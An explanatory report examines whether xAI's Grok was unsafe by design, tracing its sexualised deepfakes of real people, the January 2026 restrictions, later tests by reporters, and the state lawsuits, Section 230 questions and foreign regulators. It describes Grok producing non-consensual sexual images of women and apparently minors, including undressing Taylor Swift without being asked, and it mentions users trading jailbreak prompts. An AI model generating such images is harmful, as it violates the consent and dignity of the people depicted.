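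The first restriction took effect on the night of 8 to 9 January, when X limited image generation through the @grok account to paying subscribers. xAI told the Canadian commissioner that on 8 January it had also blocked the account from making sexualised deepfakes of identifiable people, but Futurism (2026) recorded that subscribers could still digitally undress people the next day. Verified users' share of the account's images rose from 22 per cent before the paywall to virtually all afterwards. Payment makes users easier to identify, which may deter some of them, but it also meant that X was charging for a feature that people were using for abuse.

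On 14 January, X announced that the @grok account would no longer edit photos of real people into revealing clothing for any user, including subscribers. It also promised to block such images on X where they are illegal. xAI says it extended its own block to the app and website the same day. That evening, reporters from The Verge used a free account in the Grok app to put a person in a bikini, according to TechYes' *X grok ai policy update deepfake bikini poses* (2026). On 20 January, AI Forensics found that Grok could still produce sexualised images of people.

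The measures worked much better on X. About half the images in AI Forensics' first sample showed people in minimal attire, but by 13 and 14 January under 10 per cent did. Most of that decline came before the 14 January announcement, so the earlier block, the paywall or both probably caused it. A week later, Conger and her colleagues found that the account mostly ignored requests for bikinis but would still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

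By 19 March, xAI had restricted the Grok Imagine section of the app and website, including the Spicy preset, to subscribers. Free users could still make a limited number of images in ordinary chat. X told the Canadian commissioner that month that "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" had fallen by about half. The commissioner replied that nobody could judge this claim without knowing the original number of violations.

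Wired looked again in June 2026 and found, among hundreds of public links to Grok's website, dozens of highly sexualised images and videos of real women, including celebrities and the congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. It also found fully explicit videos of women who seemed to be invented, which went well beyond the upper-body nudity that Musk had described. When Wired tried similar requests elsewhere, ChatGPT, Meta AI and Claude refused them, while Gemini refused one and accepted another. Researchers told Wired that xAI's newer filters seemed to have reduced the "undressing" of real people, and users on deepfake forums were complaining about the filters. The images Wired had found disappeared after it asked xAI about them.

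The same month, the Canadian commissioner reported that xAI had still not shown that its safeguards worked. He had recommended that xAI suspend Grok Imagine until it could. The company declined, but promised him quarterly reports with statistics on how well its measures performed.

In late 2026, xAI still permits sexual images of invented adults but bans those of real people, and there is no sign that it has withdrawn the Spicy preset. Using Grok to put a stranger from X in a bikini is much harder than it was in the first week of January. It is much less clear whether Grok now reliably refuses to undress a celebrity lookalike, as it did not in Weatherbed's test, because the images are private by default and xAI has not published figures that would settle the question.

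## Were the modes unsafe by design?

Calling Grok unsafe by design means claiming that xAI knew about a danger and accepted it. Thirty-five American attorneys general took this view in a joint letter to xAI in January 2026, describing the problem as "a feature, not a bug". Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, agreed when he sued in November, writing that for xAI and its sister companies, "weak safeguards were not a failure but a feature", as Rankin reported in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (2026).

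The argument has four premises:

1. xAI intended Grok to produce this kind of output.
2. xAI could foresee the harm.
3. Rival companies used safeguards that xAI declined.
4. xAI expected to gain by declining them.

None of them requires xAI to have wanted anyone hurt. A landlord can make a building unsafe by leaving out smoke alarms to save money, without wanting a fire.

### What xAI intended

xAI plainly intended the insults and the nudity, and its owner has told investors so. On 20 May 2026 SpaceX filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document an American company must submit before selling shares to the public. PC Gamer's *SpaceX has listed Grok's 'spicy' mode as a risk* quotes the passage in which SpaceX named both modes and described them as "designed to generate more candid, direct, or less reserved or irreverent outputs". SpaceX listed "potential nonconsensual or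 exploitative imagery" among the risks, according to Wired's *SpaceX Listed Grok’s ‘Spicy’ Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing*.

SpaceX's warning is weaker than a confession, because securities law obliges companies to list what might go wrong, and The Jerusalem Post points out that doing so also helps protect them from later claims. It is also poor evidence of what xAI expected in August 2025, because SpaceX wrote it nine months after Spicy mode came out and four months after the scandal on X.

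Wired also reported that, as of December 2025, SpaceX had set aside $530 million for possible litigation losses. Only some of that money could relate to Grok's sexual images.

It is harder to say whether xAI intended Grok to make sexual images of people who had not agreed to them. Its own rules forbid such images. Adults are entitled to make explicit pictures of invented people, and a preset for doing so need not hurt anyone. Musk said in March 2026 that "if it's allowed in an R-rated movie, it's allowed in Grok Imagine." This standard covers how explicit an image can be, but it doesn't address the consent that actors in R-rated films give and that Taylor Swift did not give for Grok's videos of her.

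The best evidence that Musk approved of the trend on X is the picture of himself in a bikini that he shared on 31 December. The City of Baltimore's *Complaint* (2026) calls the post an endorsement that worked as marketing, and notes that he commented "Perfect" and reacted to other users with laughing emojis. It also overstates the post's effect by placing the estimated three million sexualised images in the eleven days after it. That count began two days before the post, and X had added its "Edit Image" button a week earlier, so the post can't explain all of the surge. Musk was also joking about a picture of himself, which is far from proof that he wanted users to undress strangers.

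### What xAI could foresee

Foreseeability is the best supported of the four premises, because earlier rules at xAI and X suggest that both companies had anticipated this kind of misuse. Baltimore's lawyers point to xAI's acceptable use policy of January 2025, which already banned pornographic likenesses of real people and the sexualisation of children. A year earlier, X's then chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, had sent a Senate committee a list of material that X prohibited, including images that put someone's face on another person's nude body.

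In June 2025, two months before Spicy mode was released, a reporter for Glamour described how a user had got Grok to add what looked like semen to her face in a photo she had uploaded. The Swift video and the consumer groups' letter followed in August. Complaints about Grok undressing women already dated back seven months when X added a button for editing other people's pictures in December.

New Mexico, which sued on 1 December 2026, alleges that employees and testers had warned the companies as well. These warnings could become the most damaging evidence in any of the cases, depending on their dates. A warning from July 2025 would mean that xAI released Spicy mode over its own staff's objections, whereas one from January 2026 would only show that it responded slowly. Bot Mutiny's *New Mexico Sues Musk and xAI Over Grok* (2026) observes that the state's announcement does not give the dates.

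The company blames "bad actors" who found ways to misuse the tool. SpaceX similarly tells investors in its amended filing, the *S-1/A*, that third parties have used its AI for improper purposes and that it may not have control over what they do. People who make illegal images are indeed responsible for them, and xAI sued some of them in July 2026, but their guilt does not remove the manufacturer's. "Found ways to misuse" is an odd description of someone who types "put her in a bikini" under a photo and gets that. It better describes the users who traded jailbreak prompts, though Jones alleges that Musk's companies were slow to deal with those too.

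### What rivals did

Other companies' filters sometimes fail. Gemini accepted one of Wired's test requests in June 2026, so Jones was too generous to xAI's rivals in arguing that most major AI developers had designed their products so that nobody could use them to make sexualised images. xAI can reasonably complain when critics write as if only Grok had ever made a deepfake. But xAI offered nudity as a menu option, which is different from having a filter that sometimes fails.

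Jones also wrote that xAI had "stripped out industry-standard safeguards". The history supports him on nudity, because xAI dropped its own earlier ban to launch Spicy mode. He overstates other points, because xAI did keep one sensible safeguard at launch, which blocked the use of Spicy with uploaded photos of real people. He has a stronger case when he cites the published instructions that told Grok to "assume good intent", since xAI wrote those itself.

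### What xAI gained

Musk had a reason to want Grok to stand out. SpaceX reported that 117 million people a month were using Grok's AI features in early 2026, while OpenAI claimed more than 900 million weekly users for ChatGPT. Jones called Grok a "lagging product" that xAI was trying to push to tens of millions of new users. xAI had advertised Grok from the start as the chatbot that would answer questions that other chatbots rejected.

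It is harder to show that the sexual images made money. Baltimore and Virginia emphasize the January paywall, which Jones said "simply made that generation profitable". Wired's figures from the filing are suggestive. Revenue from subscriptions to Grok and X rose by $365 million in 2025 and by $177 million in the first quarter of 2026 alone, but those figures cover every reason for subscribing to either service. Advertising sales fell by $100 million in the same quarter, which SpaceX attributed to an overhaul of its tools for advertisers, and the AI division had an operating loss of more than $6.3 billion in 2025. There is no sign yet that the images succeeded as a business plan, if they were one, but the argument depends only on a profit motive, which is easy to believe.

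### The cases against xAI

The first official responses in the United States were letters. In January 2026, *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*, from the California Attorney General's Office, cited state laws that cover anyone who creates sexual images of people without their consent, or who facilitates or aids their creation. Under laws like these, a prosecutor may not have to decide whether Grok or its user "made" the picture.

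The 35 attorneys general asked xAI how it would stop Grok producing such images, remove the existing ones and act against the users responsible. They also wanted X users to control whether Grok could edit their content, according to the Maryland Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Brown Demands Action from xAI*. The signatories included the attorneys general of Utah, Idaho and Kansas as well as New York, which makes the complaint hard to dismiss as a Democratic campaign against Musk, though both attorneys general who sued in November are Democrats.

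Four governments have since gone to court:

| Who sued | Date | Main legal basis | What they want |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baltimore | 24 March 2026 | City consumer protection ordinance | Penalties, a court order, restitution and surrender of profits |
| Virginia | 23 November 2026 | Virginia Consumer Protection Act | $2,500 per wilful violation, a court order and surrender of profits |
| Oregon | 23 November 2026 | State consumer protection law | Similar to Virginia |
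| New Mexico | 1 December 2026 | Unfair Practices Act and public nuisance | $5,000 per wilful violation, a court order, surrender of profits and steps to end the nuisance |

All four rely on consumer protection law, which punishes companies for deceiving customers or treating them unfairly. A state could therefore win by showing that the companies promised safeguards that did not exist or did not work, without proving that anything was unsafe by design. Baltimore's lawyers quote X's claim of "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation. Jones says X misled people in January when it announced that Grok would no longer edit real people into revealing clothes, because users could still make such images in the separate app and on the website.

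The states say that xAI openly advertised a mode for nudity and also that it deceived the public about how safe Grok was. These claims are in slight tension, because xAI could reply that nobody who pressed a button marked "Spicy" was misled. That reply would not cover a woman who had never opened Grok Imagine and who posted her holiday photos on X believing that its rules protected her.

New Mexico's suit is the most ambitious, and it names both Musk and his companies. The complaint is 83 pages long, according to Willis (2026), *New Mexico sues Elon Musk, xAI over Grok images of children*. The state says that Grok made dozens of sexualised images of New Mexicans, some of them children, and that xAI trained it on photos from X "without notice or consent". According to MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk and xAI over Grok child abuse images* (2026), the state also says that Grok will answer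 a request for a "transparent bikini" with what looks like a real nude photo, "no matter how young that individual is". The state will need recent examples to support this last claim, because reporters found as early as January that the Grok account was ignoring most requests for bikinis.

Bot Mutiny found no answer from Musk to the suit by 3 December, but in January he denied knowing of any naked images of minors made by Grok. His denial was narrow because it covered only naked images, while most of the images that researchers counted on X showed people in underwear or swimwear. It is also hard to reconcile with the photorealistic sexual images of apparently very young people that AI Forensics recovered from Grok's website.

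The four state cases are days or weeks old, and none has gone to trial. The Virginia and Oregon complaints draw heavily on press investigations, as Rankin notes, so they should not count as independent confirmation of what journalists had already found. If the cases go forward, the main new evidence they produce will probably be xAI's internal documents.

Private plaintiffs have used a more direct theory. Ashley St. Clair, a writer who has a child with Musk, sued xAI in January 2026 over sexualised images of her. She alleged a design defect, meaning that the product was dangerous because of how the company designed it. In many American states, a plaintiff has to show that a safer design was practical and that leaving it out made the product unreasonably dangerous. Rivals' safeguards therefore become central as evidence that a safer design was possible, and the company's intentions are largely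 irrelevant. *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk’s SpaceX over Grok’s sexual deepfakes* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a class action in which the plaintiffs say that Grok's tools turned their childhood photos into abuse material. In a federal suit, Amani Al-Khatahtbeh, the founder of MuslimGirl.com, alleges that Grok posted sexualised images of her, including some that removed her hijab.

### Section 230

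Internet companies usually defend against lawsuits over harmful posts by citing Section 230, a 1996 provision of American law. It prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of "information provided by another information content provider". If a user libels someone in a post on X, the victim can sue the user but generally not X.

The statute protects a platform only for information provided by "another" content provider, and it defines a content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information. A user who uploads a deepfake made elsewhere has provided it, but when Grok makes the picture, xAI's own model generates the whole image. Baltimore's lawyers drew on this distinction in their complaint, arguing that Grok "functions as the creator of these images, not merely a passive tool". Justice Neil Gorsuch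 similarly suggested during a Supreme Court hearing in 2023 that AI-generated content goes beyond what the law protects, though his remark is not binding.

xAI could argue in its defence that Grok only carried out instructions, much as an image editor would. On X, a user chose the victim, supplied her photo and asked Grok to put her in a bikini. Courts have often protected neutral tools that people use unlawfully, and have asked whether the company materially contributed to what made the content illegal.

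That argument is much weaker for Spicy mode. In the Swift test, the reporter asked for a singer at a festival, and xAI's preset and model took her top off, so any illegal element came from the company. Section 230 is also unlikely to protect X and xAI against the claim that they made false promises, because those statements were their own. This may be one reason the states chose consumer law.

### Regulators abroad

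Governments outside the United States acted sooner. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok in January 2026 and restored access within weeks. The European Commission and Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened investigations into X that month, and SpaceX told investors in May that it still faced inquiries in the United States and elsewhere. Canada's privacy commissioner reported in June, and xAI still has to give him quarterly figures. Musk accused the British government of looking for an excuse for censorship. That objection has some merit against a proposal to block a whole social network where millions of people argue about politics, but very little against a rule that stops software from digitally undressing strangers.

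### How well the example fits

Clare McGlynn, a law professor at Durham University, was making this argument about Spicy mode months before the flood of images on X. "This is not misogyny by accident, it is by design," she told the BBC in August 2025, after the Swift videos. She said that platforms like X could have prevented them but had chosen not to. She has a good case on the Swift videos, because xAI built a button for nudity, connected it to a model that could draw famous faces, and did not stop it from producing nude images of famous people.

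The argument fits Unhinged mode less well, although the mode meets most of its premises. xAI wanted the swearing, could guess that some people would dislike it, and promoted shouting that OpenAI treated as a fault. But the mode usually doesn't seriously harm anyone who hadn't agreed to take part. The people most at risk are children who get past the age check, passengers in a shared car and people in a fragile state of mind. The risks to them are good reasons for better age checks and clearer labels, but don't make the persona comparable to a tool that can produce a nude picture of someone's classmate.

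Warnings, settings and subscriptions all address the user, but deepfakes put the person depicted at risk. Baltimore's lawyers argue, in terms drawn from consumer law, that people cannot reasonably avoid this harm because Grok can make images of them without their notice or participation.

It is less clear how much harm the Spicy preset itself caused. Stanciuc reports that Virginia and Oregon describe it as a mode that turns existing photos of people into sexual images. At launch it did not do that to uploaded photos, though it may have for part of that autumn. The January images came mainly from photo editing on X, which needed no preset, and the complaints about undressing began before Spicy mode existed. Most of the January images would probably still have appeared if xAI had only deleted the preset in September 2025, whereas stopping Grok from sexualising photos of real people on X would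 have prevented most of them.

The preset may still have indirectly weakened the safeguards on X. The @grok account used the same image model as the app, where xAI had replaced a simple ban on nudity with filters. But this effect is only an inference, and the internal documents that could confirm it are not public.

Grok is a common example of deliberately unsafe design, but calling it the standard example is an overstatement. The people who cite it are mostly critics and government lawyers arguing a case, and they nearly always mean the sexual images, whereas SpaceX mentioned Unhinged and Spicy modes in the same sentence of its warning to investors. Photo editing on X is a better example than either mode. X let anyone alter a stranger's picture without asking her and had Grok post the result publicly, often under her own post, even after months of complaints about this practice.
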